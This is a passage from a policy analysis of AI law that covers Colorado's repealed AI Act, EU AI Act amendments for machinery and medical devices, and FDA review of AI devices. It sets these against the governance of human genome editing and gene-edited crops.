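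Colorado tried to prevent such cases with its AI Act, signed in May 2024. The act covered "high-risk" AI systems used in important decisions, such as those about jobs, housing and health care. Companies that built or used these systems would have had to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. They would also have had to run risk management programs and assess the systems' effects every year, and so look for bias before anyone complained.

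These duties never took effect. Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* reports that Colorado first postponed the law from February 2026 to 30 June. In April, a federal court stayed enforcement while Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department challenged the law's constitutionality, according to Illinois Lawyer Now's *The Colorado AI Act Everyone Was Preparing For No Longer Exists* (2026). Governor Jared Polis, who had expressed reservations when he signed the original law, signed a replacement on 14 May. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) attributes the change to worries about overregulation, reflected in the Trump administration's campaign against state AI laws and the EU's delays to its own act.

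Colorado's new law covers "automated decision-making technology" that materially influences important decisions about people. It drops the earlier act's duty to prevent discrimination (DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026)) and its annual assessments, but companies must still keep records and tell people about their use of the technology. Only the state attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation (ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*). It takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless xAI's lawsuit delays it (Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026)).

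Mobley's lawsuit is older than Colorado's AI Act and has outlasted it, which counts in favor of general law. Companies can lobby against a new statute before it takes effect, but they would find it far harder to get Congress to repeal civil rights law. But Mobley could sue only because he suspected that software had rejected him. The notices required by Colorado's new law could help applicants who suspect nothing. Once they learn that an automated tool influenced a decision, they can challenge it under ordinary discrimination law, so a short AI-specific rule would have made the older law easier to use.

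### Results and remaining gaps

| Instrument | Result by December 2026 | Time taken | Gap left |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR: Italy's case against OpenAI | Temporary ban on ChatGPT; €15 million fine, which a court annulled | Four months from ChatGPT's release to the ban; three more years to the annulment | No ruling on whether the training was lawful |
| GDPR: EDPB opinion on AI models | Confirmation that the GDPR can apply to a trained model | Two years from ChatGPT's release | No agreed test for anonymity and no reliable way to erase one person's data |
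| EU product liability directive | Software counts as a product; courts can presume a defect | Just over four years from proposal to application | No compensation for discrimination or purely financial loss |
| EU AI Liability Directive | Withdrawal | Three years from proposal to withdrawal | Fault claims remain under differing national rules |
| US liability law: *Garcia* | Early ruling that the app is a product; confidential settlement | Two years from lawsuit to dismissal | No verdict; later victims face a bankrupt company |
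| US consumer protection law: FTC investigation | Subpoenas and demands for testimony | Months, and continuing | No findings yet; limited power to fine |
| US employment law: *Mobley* | Software vendors can be liable as employers' agents | Nearly four years, and continuing | No ruling on whether the software discriminates |
| Colorado AI Act | Repeal before it took effect | Two years from signing to repeal | The replacement has no duty to prevent discrimination |

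## AI rules inside and outside product-safety law

Product-safety law requires checks before a product is sold, whereas lawsuits follow an injury. In the EU, the maker of a toy, a lift or a heart monitor must first show that the product is safe, and for riskier products an independent testing body must agree. Most of these laws are older than the AI Act. After the Act passed, a company that put AI into one of these products faced two laws covering it. In 2026 EU legislators had to decide whether to keep both or fold the AI rules into the older laws, and they chose differently for machinery than for medical devices.

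### How Annex I works

The Act treats AI in a product as high-risk if the AI is a safety component of the product, or is itself the product, under one of the EU laws listed in Annex I, and that law requires an independent body to assess the product before sale. For example, software that detects a person in front of a forklift and applies the brakes is a safety component, while software that reads scans for signs of cancer is itself a medical device.

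The maker's duties then depend on which half of the annex lists the law. Section A originally contained twelve laws, including those on machinery, toys, lifts, radio equipment, medical devices and in vitro diagnostics (tests on samples such as blood). A company that makes a Section A product must follow both the sectoral law and the Act's high-risk duties, including those on training data, logs and security. It doesn't need two approvals, because the assessment procedure in the sectoral law also covers the Act's requirements.

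Section B covers cars, trains, aircraft and some other transport. The Act still classes safety-critical AI in these products as high-risk, but almost none of its duties apply directly. Instead, the Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes detailed rules under the sectoral law. This is weaker than applying them, and the Commission has no deadline for transport. Legislators can also leave this instruction out by mistake. They put it into aviation law in 2024 but missed several places where it belonged, so *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the Act, added it to seven more articles.

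### The fight over Section A

The Commission proposed this amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, on 19 November 2025, mainly to postpone the rules on high-risk AI because the technical standards companies needed were late. Inside Privacy's *MEPs Adopt Joint Position on Proposed Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reports that in March both Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, backed fixed later dates for those rules.

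On 26 March, Parliament also voted by a large majority to move medical devices and diagnostics from Section A to Section B, according to Medical Device Network (2026), and it pushed to move the other Section A products too. Germany supported the idea. *EU AI Act reform talks stall as key compliance deadline looms* (Bracy, 2026) reports that Chancellor Friedrich Merz argued that sectoral rules already covered many of these products, and that Siemens, the German engineering company, called for an end to "double regulation."

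DigitalEurope, a trade association for technology companies, said the reform could avoid up to €31 billion in unnecessary compliance costs. That number is an upper limit from an association whose members would save the money. The association also assumes an answer to the main question, which is how many of the costs are unnecessary.

Some of the strongest objections came from Parliament's negotiators. Brando Benifei warned that a complete shift would split the Act into "twelve separate compliance logics." Michael McNamara accepted that overlapping duties were a problem but feared that moving AI rules into sectoral laws could be "deregulatory rather than simplifying," according to Casovan (2026), in *AI Act Omnibus*. More than 40 civil society organizations raised the same concern.

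Each side was right about a different kind of company. A firm that makes only lifts can comply more easily if all its obligations are in the lift law. A firm that sells person-detecting software to makers of lifts, forklifts and toys would prefer one set of AI rules, because it might otherwise have to test the same software in three ways. Large manufacturers, which are mostly in the first group, lobbied hardest for the change.

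This dispute ended the April talks. Conventus Law finds the collapse striking because the institutions already agreed on the delay. Without a deal, the duties for uses such as hiring would have started on 2 August 2026. Kim van Sparrentak, a Green member of Parliament, told Reuters that companies that had prepared now faced "regulatory chaos."

Under the May compromise, machinery moved to Section B, while medical devices, diagnostics, radio equipment, toys and the other products stayed in Section A, as the Council wanted. Parliament approved the text on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The text came into force on 27 July, six days before the old deadline.

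### What the amending regulation changed

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 27 July 2026 | The regulation comes into force and machinery moves to Section B |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans begin on AI that makes sexual images of identifiable people without consent or child sexual abuse material; generative systems already on sale before August must mark their output as artificial |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for the Commission to limit duplicate duties, and for national regulatory sandboxes to open |
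| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties start for uses such as hiring, education and credit scoring |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties start for AI in Section A products; the replacement rules for machinery must apply |
| 2 August 2030 | Older high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply |

The duties for AI in products were delayed by a year, from August 2027 to August 2028. If a company has sold at least one unit of a product model before the duties start, it can keep selling that model without meeting them until it significantly changes the design. This spares companies from reassessing old products, but it also rewards them for launching in July 2028 instead of September and gives them a reason to put off redesigns that could make their software safer.

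The regulation also narrowed the definition of a safety component. AI no longer counts if its only purpose is to help users, improve performance, add convenience or check quality for reasons unrelated to safety. However, it still counts if its failure would endanger health or safety. The forklift's braking software therefore still counts, while software that picks the fastest route for a warehouse robot doesn't, unless a bad route could hurt someone. The company that makes the software will usually be the first to judge whether it could.

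Radio equipment stayed in Section A, but its makers also got a concession. AI in a connected product no longer counts as high-risk merely because the product needs an independent assessment for possible radio interference.

Legislators added Article 2(13) for the products that remain in Section A. By 2 August 2027 the Commission must specify which of the Act's duties it will limit, and for which AI systems, because a sectoral law already gives equal or better protection. It may not reduce the Act's overall level of protection, and Parliament or the Council can block its decision.

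This replaces the argument over which law should govern a product with a comparison of individual duties, which seems a better way to handle overlap. For example, makers of medical devices already run quality management systems and keep technical files, so the Commission could plausibly drop some of those duties. The Act's rules on biased training data would be harder to drop, because device law doesn't spell out anything similar. However, a sectoral law can qualify by giving equivalent protection of health, safety "or" fundamental rights, so a device rule might pass by matching the Act on safety even if it doesn't on discrimination. The condition about overall protection should prevent a bad result, but the Commission itself decides whether it has met that condition.

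Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that legislators' changes to it are "more cosmetic than real." The second criticism is fair for most products, which will face nearly the same duties later, but machinery got a real change. How much Article 2(13) matters depends on how the Commission uses it.

### Machinery

Unions objected to the machinery decision. Ståhl and Romani (2026), writing for the European Trade Union Confederation in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, imagine a forklift with AI that is supposed to detect an imminent collision. A worker steps out from behind some boxes, the software fails to recognize a person, and the driver has to brake by hand. Afterward nobody can tell whether the sensors, the training data or the model was at fault, because there is no record.

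The AI Act has rules on training data, logs, bias and security for this kind of system. Ståhl and Romani say the EU's machinery law has no equivalent, and that workers are now in a "two-year limbo" until the Commission writes one. They blame sustained lobbying by parts of the machinery industry.

The limbo is less serious than it sounds, because even if machinery had stayed in Section A, its AI duties would have started only in August 2028, as they will for lifts and medical devices. The unions' example also overlooks part of the EU's 2023 Machinery Regulation, which will apply from January 2027. It requires an independent assessment of safety components that change their behavior through machine learning, and it requires software-based safety systems to record data on their safety decisions. But the records are for regulators checking compliance, so a driver or safety representative may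 never see them. The unions have a stronger case on training data.

Their better argument is that the Commission might be late or write weaker rules. For products in Section A, the duties start automatically. For machinery, the Commission must first adopt a delegated act, a rule that legislators authorize it to write and that Parliament or the Council can veto. The EU has just postponed the whole high-risk regime because the supporting work wasn't ready, so the Commission could easily be late. Legislators could have made the Act's own duties apply to machinery if the Commission missed the date, but they didn't.

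Until machinery has AI standards of its own, companies can use the AI Act's standards to show that they comply. Ståhl and Romani reply that standards explain how to meet a legal requirement but can't create one.

The European Union's regulation limits how much the Commission can leave out. The machinery rules must reflect the Act's requirements on risk, data, records, oversight and accuracy, as well as its rules on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents. They must also give a consistent level of protection.

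But the list for machinery leaves out duties that fall on companies other than the manufacturer. Article 25 of the Act requires a company that supplies an AI model for a high-risk system to agree in writing with the system's maker on the information and technical access the maker needs. Article 26 requires employers to tell workers and their representatives before using high-risk AI in the workplace. Neither duty fits easily into a law about how manufacturers design machines.

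A forklift maker that buys its vision software may have to bargain for information that a lift maker can demand, and warehouse workers may lose a right to be told about the system. National labor law or a contract could fill these gaps in some places. The gaps are still the clearest example of what can be lost when legislators move AI rules into product-safety law, because they copied the requirements for the product but not the rules for everyone else who affects its safety.

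### Medical devices

Makers of medical devices wanted the same move. Their trade association, MedTech Europe, makes the case in *Smarter regulation, not deregulation*. A company that makes AI software for detecting cancer in tissue samples must already prove that the software works clinically, monitor it after sale and manage its safety throughout its life. The association argues that a separate approval process for the AI would duplicate this work without adding any meaningful safety check. It makes the same point about AI in continuous glucose monitors, where the risk to the patient can't be separated from the device.

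A device maker follows the procedure in device law, and the AI requirements form part of that assessment, so the complaint about a separate process is overstated. The Act does add requirements, and their value depends on whether device law already covers the same issues. The Act's preamble lists risks it describes as specific to AI, such as bias, unpredictable behavior, attacks by outsiders and a lack of transparency.

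A clinical study might show that software for detecting skin cancer in photographs works well on average. A careful assessor might also ask under device law whether the training images suit the people the software will be used on, including people with darker skin, but the AI Act requires the maker to address that question.

Health groups made a different argument to Parliament in March. According to Health Action International's *Medical AI at Risk* (2026), AI devices in Section B would keep the high-risk label but lose any meaningful high-risk obligations. The group also rejected the proposed remedy of copying the Act's requirements into device law.

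Moving to Section B could also deprive device makers of a useful permission. A new Article 4a lets companies process sensitive data, such as data on ethnicity, when they strictly need it to detect and correct bias, provided they protect the data and delete it afterward. This eases a problem that the UNSW Allens Hub saw in Australia, where organizations avoid holding data that would reveal discrimination. But Article 4a is not among the few provisions that apply directly to Section B products. Unless device law reproduced it, a company checking whether its software misses more cancers in one ethnic group would have to rely on the general privacy rules.

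Judged by the strength of existing law, medical devices were the obvious candidate to move, since makers already need clinical evidence and, for riskier devices, an independent assessment. Legislators moved machinery instead, and the preamble justifies this by the "specific nature" of the sector, which explains very little. A better reason would be that the main risk from AI in a machine is injury, which machinery law exists to prevent, while medical AI can also work less well for some groups of patients in ways that are hard to notice.

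### A second attempt through device law

The May deal did not settle the matter for medical devices. In December 2025 the Commission had also proposed reforming the EU's Medical Devices Regulation and its sister law on diagnostics. According to its official title, quoted by the European Economic and Social Committee (2026), the proposal would amend the list of laws in the AI Act's Annex I.

Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026) explains that device law would become the primary framework. Sebastian Fischer of the testing company TÜV SÜD told RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, that the Act's requirements for medical AI would in effect move into an annex of the device laws. After the May deal, MedTech Europe called this reform "the critical vehicle" for the concerns the deal had left unresolved. After losing the argument over Annex I,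 the industry could now try again in a different law, with health ministers and Parliament's health committee taking part.

In September, as EU health ministers met, TÜV-Verband, which represents German testing organizations, warned in *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026) that medical devices could be taken out of the AI Act as part of the device reform. It called this a "Sektor-Exit" (sector exit) and asked whether politicians wanted to demand AI tests while scrapping AI rules.

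Parliament's health committee voted on 3 December and largely kept the Commission's proposal, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. The same day, TÜV-Verband said that exemptions from the AI Act and fewer independent checks could create new risks for patients. The Council adopted its own position on 8 December, and TÜV-Verband's *Medizinprodukte* again warned of lower safety requirements for AI. The association suggested lighter and cheaper checks for manufacturers with a proven record of quality, instead of lower requirements for everyone.

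Its members earn money from testing, so it has a financial reason to oppose fewer checks. That interest matters less for AI, because testing bodies would probably examine AI devices whichever law contained the requirements. Its concern that the requirements might be cut back when they move to another law deserves more weight than its concern about the number of tests.

The full Parliament aims to vote in early 2027, according to the Council of the EU (2026), and will then have to negotiate with the Council. Meanwhile, the Commission must decide by August 2027 which AI duties to limit for medical devices under Article 2(13). It may be working out exceptions to rules that legislators are about to move into device law. A company preparing a device for 2028 can't yet know which law will contain its AI duties. Gilbert, a specialist quoted by Medical Device Network, welcomed the plan to put AI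 requirements into device law but expected a "disorderly transition" first.

### Review under general device law in the United States

This dispute does not arise in the United States, which has no AI act to overlap with its device law. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews medical AI under the same statute as other devices, the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. Software counts as a device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. Many moderate-risk devices reach the market through 510(k) clearance, in which the maker shows that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale.

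That process suits products that stay much the same. A maker has to return to the FDA before any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, but a company with AI software may want to retrain it on new data several times a year. In December 2022 Congress addressed this problem by amending the general statute. A maker can now submit a "predetermined change control plan" with its application, describing the changes it expects to make and how it will test each one. Once the FDA approves the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new application.

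For example, a company that sells software for spotting strokes on brain scans could get permission in advance to retrain it on images from new scanners, as long as the software still catches a set share of the strokes in a fixed test. If the company wanted the software to detect tumors too, it would need a new review.

The American provision applies to any device, whether or not it contains AI. The EU's AI Act has a similar rule for systems that keep learning after sale. A change does not trigger a new assessment if the maker described it at the first one. Legislators therefore reached much the same answer by amending general law in the US and writing AI law in the EU.

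General device law is weaker in other respects. A company may be able to show that its software is equivalent to an older product by running it on stored scans, which can leave open whether patients do any better. This weakness comes from the standard for clearance, so it would affect other devices too, and the FDA could ask for more evidence without a new AI law.

Generative AI, which produces new text or images, is a harder case. A change plan works because the maker can say beforehand what will change and how to measure the result. A chatbot that answers any medical question has no short list of outputs to test. Its seller may also depend on a general-purpose model that another firm updates. American device law puts most of the responsibility on the device maker, who must get information about the model by contract. In the EU, Article 25 makes the model's supplier share that responsibility,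 at least for products that stay in Section A.

The FDA's authority also depends on what a maker intends a product to do. A general chatbot that isn't marketed as a medical product usually falls outside device review, even if many people ask it about chest pain.

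## Lessons from the governance of genome editing

Governments have faced the same choice over genome editing for longer than they have over AI. Modern genome editing dates from 2012, when researchers showed that CRISPR, a system bacteria use against viruses, could cut DNA at a chosen place. Scientists soon held summits on its ethics, and European judges had to decide whether an edited crop fell under a law written for older genetic engineering. The summits tested what principles can do without binding rules, and the crop laws show what can happen when legislators write a technique into a statute.

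### What the summits agreed

Human genome editing covers three activities with very different risks. Somatic editing changes cells in a patient's body, and the patient's children normally don't inherit the change. Germline editing changes embryos, eggs or sperm for laboratory research. In heritable editing, a clinic places an edited embryo in a womb, and the resulting child can pass the change on.

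More than 3,000 scientists from over 50 countries took part in the first International Summit on Human Genome Editing in 2015, according to *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China* (Zou, Li and Tao, 2025). The organizing committee supported laboratory research under legal and ethical oversight and thought regulators could evaluate somatic treatments within their existing frameworks. It opposed heritable editing until scientists had resolved the safety questions and there was a consensus in favor.

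The advice on somatic editing has held up well. The FDA regulated edited cells under its existing rules for gene therapy, and in December 2023 it approved the first CRISPR treatment, Casgevy, for sickle cell disease, without Congress having to pass a genome-editing act. Existing law fitted because the treatment has a maker, a stated purpose and patients who can consent to a trial.

The advice on heritable editing failed within three years, although many other groups had given similar advice by then. *Do CRISPR Germline Ethics Statements Cut It?*, a review of their statements, found that most explicitly opposed heritable editing for now. In November 2018, just before the second summit opened in Hong Kong, the Chinese researcher He Jiankui announced the birth of the first genetically edited babies. He had started assembling his team in June 2016, about six months after the first summit.

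David Baltimore, the biologist who chaired the second summit's organizing committee, called the episode a failure of self-regulation by scientists. In its closing statement, his committee judged the risks too great for clinical trials but said it was time to define a "rigorous, responsible translational pathway" toward them, even though the scandal had broken that week. Eighteen scientists and ethicists from seven countries later called for a global moratorium. By the third summit, in 2023, the organizers were worried about the price of somatic treatments and still considered heritable editing unacceptable.

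Scientists who wanted to go ahead openly are a better test of the statements than He Jiankui, who was willing to forge documents and might have ignored a criminal law too. Denis Rebrikov, a Russian biologist, proposed editing embryos to prevent inherited deafness, despite the statements and the call for a moratorium. Zou and colleagues report that he has not done so because the Russian authorities, who have the power to refuse, have not approved it.

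Statements by scientists also have a legitimacy problem. *Governance of Heritable Human Gene Editing World-Wide and Beyond* describes the 1975 Asilomar conference, at which biologists agreed on safety rules for combining DNA from different organisms. Senator Ted Kennedy complained, "They were making public policy, and they were making it in private." The Global Observatory's proposed charter on emerging technologies grew out of much the same complaint.

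### The WHO framework

The World Health Organization (WHO) set up a committee of 18 experts in December 2018, weeks after He Jiankui's announcement. Its chairs were Margaret Hamburg, a former head of the FDA, and Edwin Cameron, a South African judge. After two years the committee published nine recommendations and a governance framework, *Human genome editing* (2021). It built the framework by applying good practice for emerging technologies in general to genome editing, so the framework is a good test of how much general good practice can cover.

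The framework starts with ideas that would suit almost any technology. Good governance should be open, revised regularly and able to deal with people who break the rules. The committee then lists 13 sets of values. Four concern how to make decisions, such as openness and responsible stewardship of science, and nine concern what to decide, such as caution, fairness, solidarity and global health justice. Most of this list would apply to AI with few changes.

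The committee's later questions are more specific and more useful. It wants officials to ask who will help people harmed in trials, whether genetic counselors will be needed, and whether any rule covers researchers who go abroad to do work that is illegal at home. It also wants them to ask whether breaking a professional society's guidelines would affect a researcher's funding or license. A Chinese official who asked this last question in 2017 would have found a serious gap.

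Next come 12 sets of tools, from legislation to conditions on research grants, patent licenses and cooperation with scientific journals. The committee then tries the framework on seven imagined cases:

- clinical trials of somatic editing for sickle cell disease
- clinical trials of somatic editing for Huntington disease
- unscrupulous clinics selling somatic editing
- editing to improve athletic ability
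- heritable editing for reproduction
- unscrupulous fertility clinics offering heritable editing
- clinical trials of editing a fetus in the womb to treat cystic fibrosis

The general values do not settle any of these cases. For example, caution and respect for parents' wishes can conflict on heritable editing, and the committee left each country to choose. It said it could encourage a coordinated global approach but not mandate one.

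The committee also had to leave safety and efficacy to a separate international commission convened by the US and British science academies. The committee's mandate excluded edited crops, edited animals, gene drives (genetic changes designed to spread through a wild population) and the collection of human genetic data. So a framework for a single technique covered only some of its uses, because a wheat breeder and a fertility doctor create different risks with the same tool.

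One of the committee's recommendations is that countries lacking staff or money strengthen their regulators in general before building anything specific to genome editing. The same advice would make sense for a small country considering an AI agency.

It is hard to tell how many of the committee's recommendations have been carried out. The committee wanted clinical trials to appear in a registry, and *Navigating the human gene editing scene and proposing a new governance framework* counts 48 trials registered with WHO since 2021 that mention gene editing. But a registry mainly records researchers who are willing to disclose their work. The committee also wanted a review of progress after three years, but no assessment had appeared by the end of 2025. The recommendation most relevant to He Jiankui was a confidential way to report malpractice, since other scientists are well placed to notice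 misuse, though that informal check failed in his case.

### Convicting He Jiankui under general law

He Jiankui wanted to make children resistant to HIV by altering a gene called CCR5. Chinese rules barred people with HIV from assisted reproduction, and the would-be fathers had the virus. *Making sense of it all* reports provincial investigators' findings that he forged ethics approval, recruited eight couples and had other people take blood tests in the couples' place. He got past four institutions, according to The Hastings Center, an American bioethics institute. Two of the women became pregnant and gave birth to three babies.

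The Library of Congress's *On Gene Edited Babies* (2018) explains that China's 2003 ethics guidelines prohibited implanting genetically modified embryos but contained no penalties. China's 2001 rules on assisted reproduction allowed fines of up to 30,000 yuan (about $4,300) on medical institutions. The criminal code had no offense of creating gene-edited babies.

Prosecutors therefore used Article 336 of the code, which punishes practicing medicine without a license. On 30 December 2019, a court in Shenzhen sentenced He to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan, about $430,000, according to Xinhua's *China Focus* (2019). Two colleagues received shorter sentences. The case took 13 months from announcement to verdict, much less than Italy's privacy case against OpenAI or Mobley's discrimination case against Workday.

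The conviction still looks lucky. Ruipeng Lei and Renzong Qiu, writing in The Hastings Center's *Chinese Bioethicists*, call it "ridiculous" that the scandal became a case of illegal medical practice. They say He Jiankui's other wrongdoing broke only administrative rules and ethical norms. In The Hastings Center's *From Gene-Edited Embryos to Covid*, Yuting Zhu and Jonathan Moreno write that if He and his team had been medical providers, prosecutors would have needed to prove malpractice. That requires a patient's death or grave harm, and harm from an edited gene may take many years to appear.

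The court could convict He Jiankui because he lacked a medical license, which had little to do with why people were appalled. A qualified doctor who did the same thing might have gone free. That gap is a stronger argument for a specific rule than the age of existing laws. Pennsylvania's suit against Character.AI also relies on medical licensing law, but there the law fits the alleged wrong better, since the state alleges that a chatbot posed as a psychiatrist.

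### The offense China wrote afterward

China's legislature then amended the criminal code. Since March 2021, anyone who implants a genetically edited or cloned human embryo into a person or an animal faces up to three years in prison if the circumstances are serious, and three to seven if particularly serious. The law does not define "serious." The three-year maximum is no longer than the sentence He had already received. *Legal reflections on the case of genome-edited babies* puts the maximum penalty for similar conduct at 10 years in Britain and 20 in France.

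Legislators could define the offense of implanting an edited embryo in one sentence because the act is concrete and a doctor knows whether an embryo has been edited. But Li (2026) argues in *The Criminal Law Regulatory Logic and Future Pathways of Gene Editing Technology* that China's provisions lag behind new techniques and leave some conduct hard to classify. In one example suggested by the WHO committee's work, a doctor might treat a man's infertility by editing cells in his testes, and his children could inherit the change. The offense might not apply, because nobody would have implanted an edited embryo.

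China then adopted a much broader rule, the State Council's *Regulation on the Administration of Clinical Research on and Clinical Translational Application* (2025), which has applied since May 2026. It covers any medical technique that works on human cells or molecules and has not yet entered clinical use in China, including embryo editing and techniques not yet invented.

Only China's top-grade hospitals may run the research, and a licensed senior physician must lead it. Two committees, one scientific and one ethical, must approve each study, and the hospital must notify the national health department within five working days. The department can suspend a study and must end one that carries major risks. Hospitals must keep records for 30 years, or permanently if the research involves offspring. Ordinary clinical use then needs the department's approval.

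China now has a general law on medical licensing, a criminal offense that names a technique, and a common procedure for new biomedical technologies. The offense prohibits one act, while the procedure identifies uncertain cases early and assigns someone to handle them.

Chinese scholars had disagreed about this design. The law professor Shi Jiayou favored a dedicated statute like Britain's Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act. Zou and colleagues preferred to regulate genome editing together with synthetic biology and other emerging life sciences. They asked whether a special statute would cover only heritable editing, all human editing, or editing in plants and animals too. Drafters of AI laws also struggle to decide what their laws should cover.

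China has also tried a shared ethics body, a national science and technology ethics committee planned in 2019, after the scandal, to cover AI, life sciences and medicine. In 2024 the committee, which had by then lost its administrative function, issued guidelines on genome editing research. Zhang (2024), in *China's ethics guidelines*, counts these as at least the fourth national version of the ban on reproductive use. The repetition suggests that China's difficulty was not a lack of agreed principles.

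### Bans on paper

Other countries had principles too. Baylis, Darnovsky and colleagues (2020), in *Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing*, surveyed 106 countries and found relevant policy documents in 96 of them. WHO's committee, of which Baylis was a member, sorted the 96 as follows:

| Policy | Heritable editing | Germline editing in the laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Permits | 0 | 11 |
| Prohibits | 70 | 19 |
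| Prohibits with exceptions | 5 | 4 |
| Unclear | 3 | 6 |
| No relevant information | 18 | 56 |

The Center for Genetics and Society's *Assessing the Global Policy Landscape for Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing* concludes that there was no policy vacuum and that countries may well be able to reach a global agreement. Two of the survey's authors worked for the Center, which is an advocacy group, but the survey's figures show wide agreement among countries on one act.

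They are much weaker evidence about enforcement. The survey counted guidelines and codes along with statutes, and placed China among the countries that prohibit heritable editing. Because of its 2003 guidelines, China would have been in that group in 2018, while He Jiankui was implanting embryos. Counts of national AI strategies or sets of AI principles are likely to have the same problem.

The American ban is also weaker than it looks, because it depends on a provision in spending laws that Congress has to keep renewing. The provision stops the FDA from considering applications for trials of heritable editing. If it lapsed, the FDA could consider a trial under the law it uses for other gene therapies. This matters because companies want to enter the field. *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe for making healthy babies* (Stein, 2026) reports that Origin Genomics, a New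 York startup, aims to prove that the benefits of editing disease-causing genes in embryos outweigh the risks.

### One trait made three ways

Governments passed binding rules for crops early, and the argument has been about what should trigger them. Process-based rules apply because of how something was made, while product-based rules apply because of what it is or does.

Take a crop that survives a weedkiller, so that a farmer can spray the whole field and kill only the weeds. A breeder can produce this trait in at least three ways:

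- **Older mutagenesis.** The breeder treats thousands of seeds with chemicals or radiation, sprays the plants and keeps the survivors.
- **CRISPR.** The breeder makes one chosen change in the plant gene that the weedkiller acts on.
- **A foreign gene.** The breeder inserts a gene, often from a bacterium, that lets the plant tolerate the weedkiller.

Mutagenesis and CRISPR can produce the same change in the same gene, although the plant from mutagenesis will usually carry many other mutations that nobody has looked for. The main environmental worry for all three crops is that farmers may rely on one weedkiller until weeds become resistant to it.

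In 1986 the US government decided to regulate biotechnology under existing laws. Its Coordinated Framework for Regulation of Biotechnology divided the work among the FDA, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the Department of Agriculture, without creating a new agency. The EPA must approve a weedkiller's use on the crop and limit its residues in food, however the breeder made the plant. This rule is technology-neutral and targets the real hazard. The FDA also applies its general food-safety law to all three crops, and developers of genetically engineered crops usually consult it voluntarily.

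The Department of Agriculture's part works less well. Its authority came from plant-pest laws, which were meant to keep out harmful insects and diseases. The department stretched these laws to cover engineered plants that contained DNA from a pest. Many early engineered crops contained such DNA because breeders used a soil bacterium that causes plant disease to carry new genes into them.

This made the rule depend on the method after all. In 2011 the department told Scotts, a lawn-care company, that its weedkiller-tolerant Kentucky bluegrass fell outside the rules because Scotts had inserted the new genes with a gene gun and used no pest DNA. The grass could spread and survive spraying like any other tolerant plant, but the old statute did not cover it. A 2020 rule moved toward judging plants by their traits and exempted some edits that conventional breeding could achieve. A federal court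 threw out that rule in December 2024, which brought back the older test.

The EU wrote a special law for genetically modified organisms (GMOs). The 2001 directive covers organisms whose genetic material has been altered in a way that does not occur naturally through mating or recombination. Genetically modified crops need a safety assessment and authorization before sale, and must then be labeled and traced. The directive exempts mutagenesis, which breeders had used for decades.

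CRISPR did not exist when legislators wrote that exemption. The French farmers' union Confédération paysanne and other groups went to court over weedkiller-tolerant crops made with newer forms of mutagenesis. In July 2018 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the exemption covered only methods with a long safety record. A crop with one CRISPR edit therefore had to go through the full GMO procedure, while a crop with the same change and many random ones from older methods did not.

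The ruling is easier to defend than its critics allow. Plants made by mutagenesis have a long history of use, and CRISPR lets breeders make many changes quickly. How a plant was made can also indicate risk, since a foreign gene may add a protein that people have never eaten. But the rule is hard to enforce because a laboratory can find a small change in a plant's DNA but often can't tell which method caused it. Inspectors then have to rely on the breeder's records.

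### The EU's repair

The European Commission proposed a reform in 2023. Parliament approved the final text without amendment in June 2026, and the Council of the EU recorded it as adopted. The reform should apply from 2028, ten years after the ruling, according to Inf'OGM, a French group that monitors GMOs.

The new rules divide plants made with newer techniques into two categories. Fresh Produce Consortium's *European Parliament Approves New Genomic Techniques* (2026) describes category 1 as plants with a limited number and type of changes that conventional breeding could also produce. Once officials have verified this, the law will treat them much like conventional plants. All other plants made with these techniques fall into category 2 and stay under GMO rules. National governments may ban growing category 2 plants, and organic farmers may not use either category, according to ISAAA's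 *European Parliament Approves New Rules for Genomic Techniques in Agriculture*.

Supporters describe this as a move from method to product, but legislators kept weedkiller-tolerant plants out of category 1. The example therefore comes out like this:

| How the breeder made the trait | United States | EU after the 2018 ruling | EU from 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older mutagenesis | No special review | Exempt from GMO rules | Still exempt |
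| CRISPR, no foreign DNA | Usually outside the plant-pest rules | Full GMO procedure | Category 2, under GMO rules |
| Foreign gene | Plant-pest review if it contains pest DNA | Full GMO procedure | Full GMO procedure |

Legislators had a reason to worry about weedkiller tolerance, but they acted on that worry for only one method. A breeder who wants to sell a weedkiller-tolerant crop in Europe still has a good reason to use radiation. If the trait is the problem, the law should cover every plant that has it.

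Inf'OGM, on the other side, objects that the reform deregulates the vast majority of new GMOs. It also notes that the EU has left its definition of a GMO unchanged. The special act applies alongside the old one. Legislators tend to add to a statutory definition in this way rather than rewrite it, because rewriting it would reopen every compromise that depends on it.

The AI Act's computing threshold for "systemic risk" is also a process-based rule, since it depends on how a developer trained the model. But the Commission itself can change the threshold, while changing the GMO rules took a court case and a new regulation. A rule that names a technique does less harm when an official can correct it.

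### Where the comparison with AI fails

Genome editing in people happens in places that governments already control. He Jiankui needed embryologists, a fertility clinic, willing couples and two pregnancies, and he had to deceive someone at almost every step. The new Chinese regulation adds duties to those steps. It can require a top-grade hospital and a licensed physician because medicine already has both.

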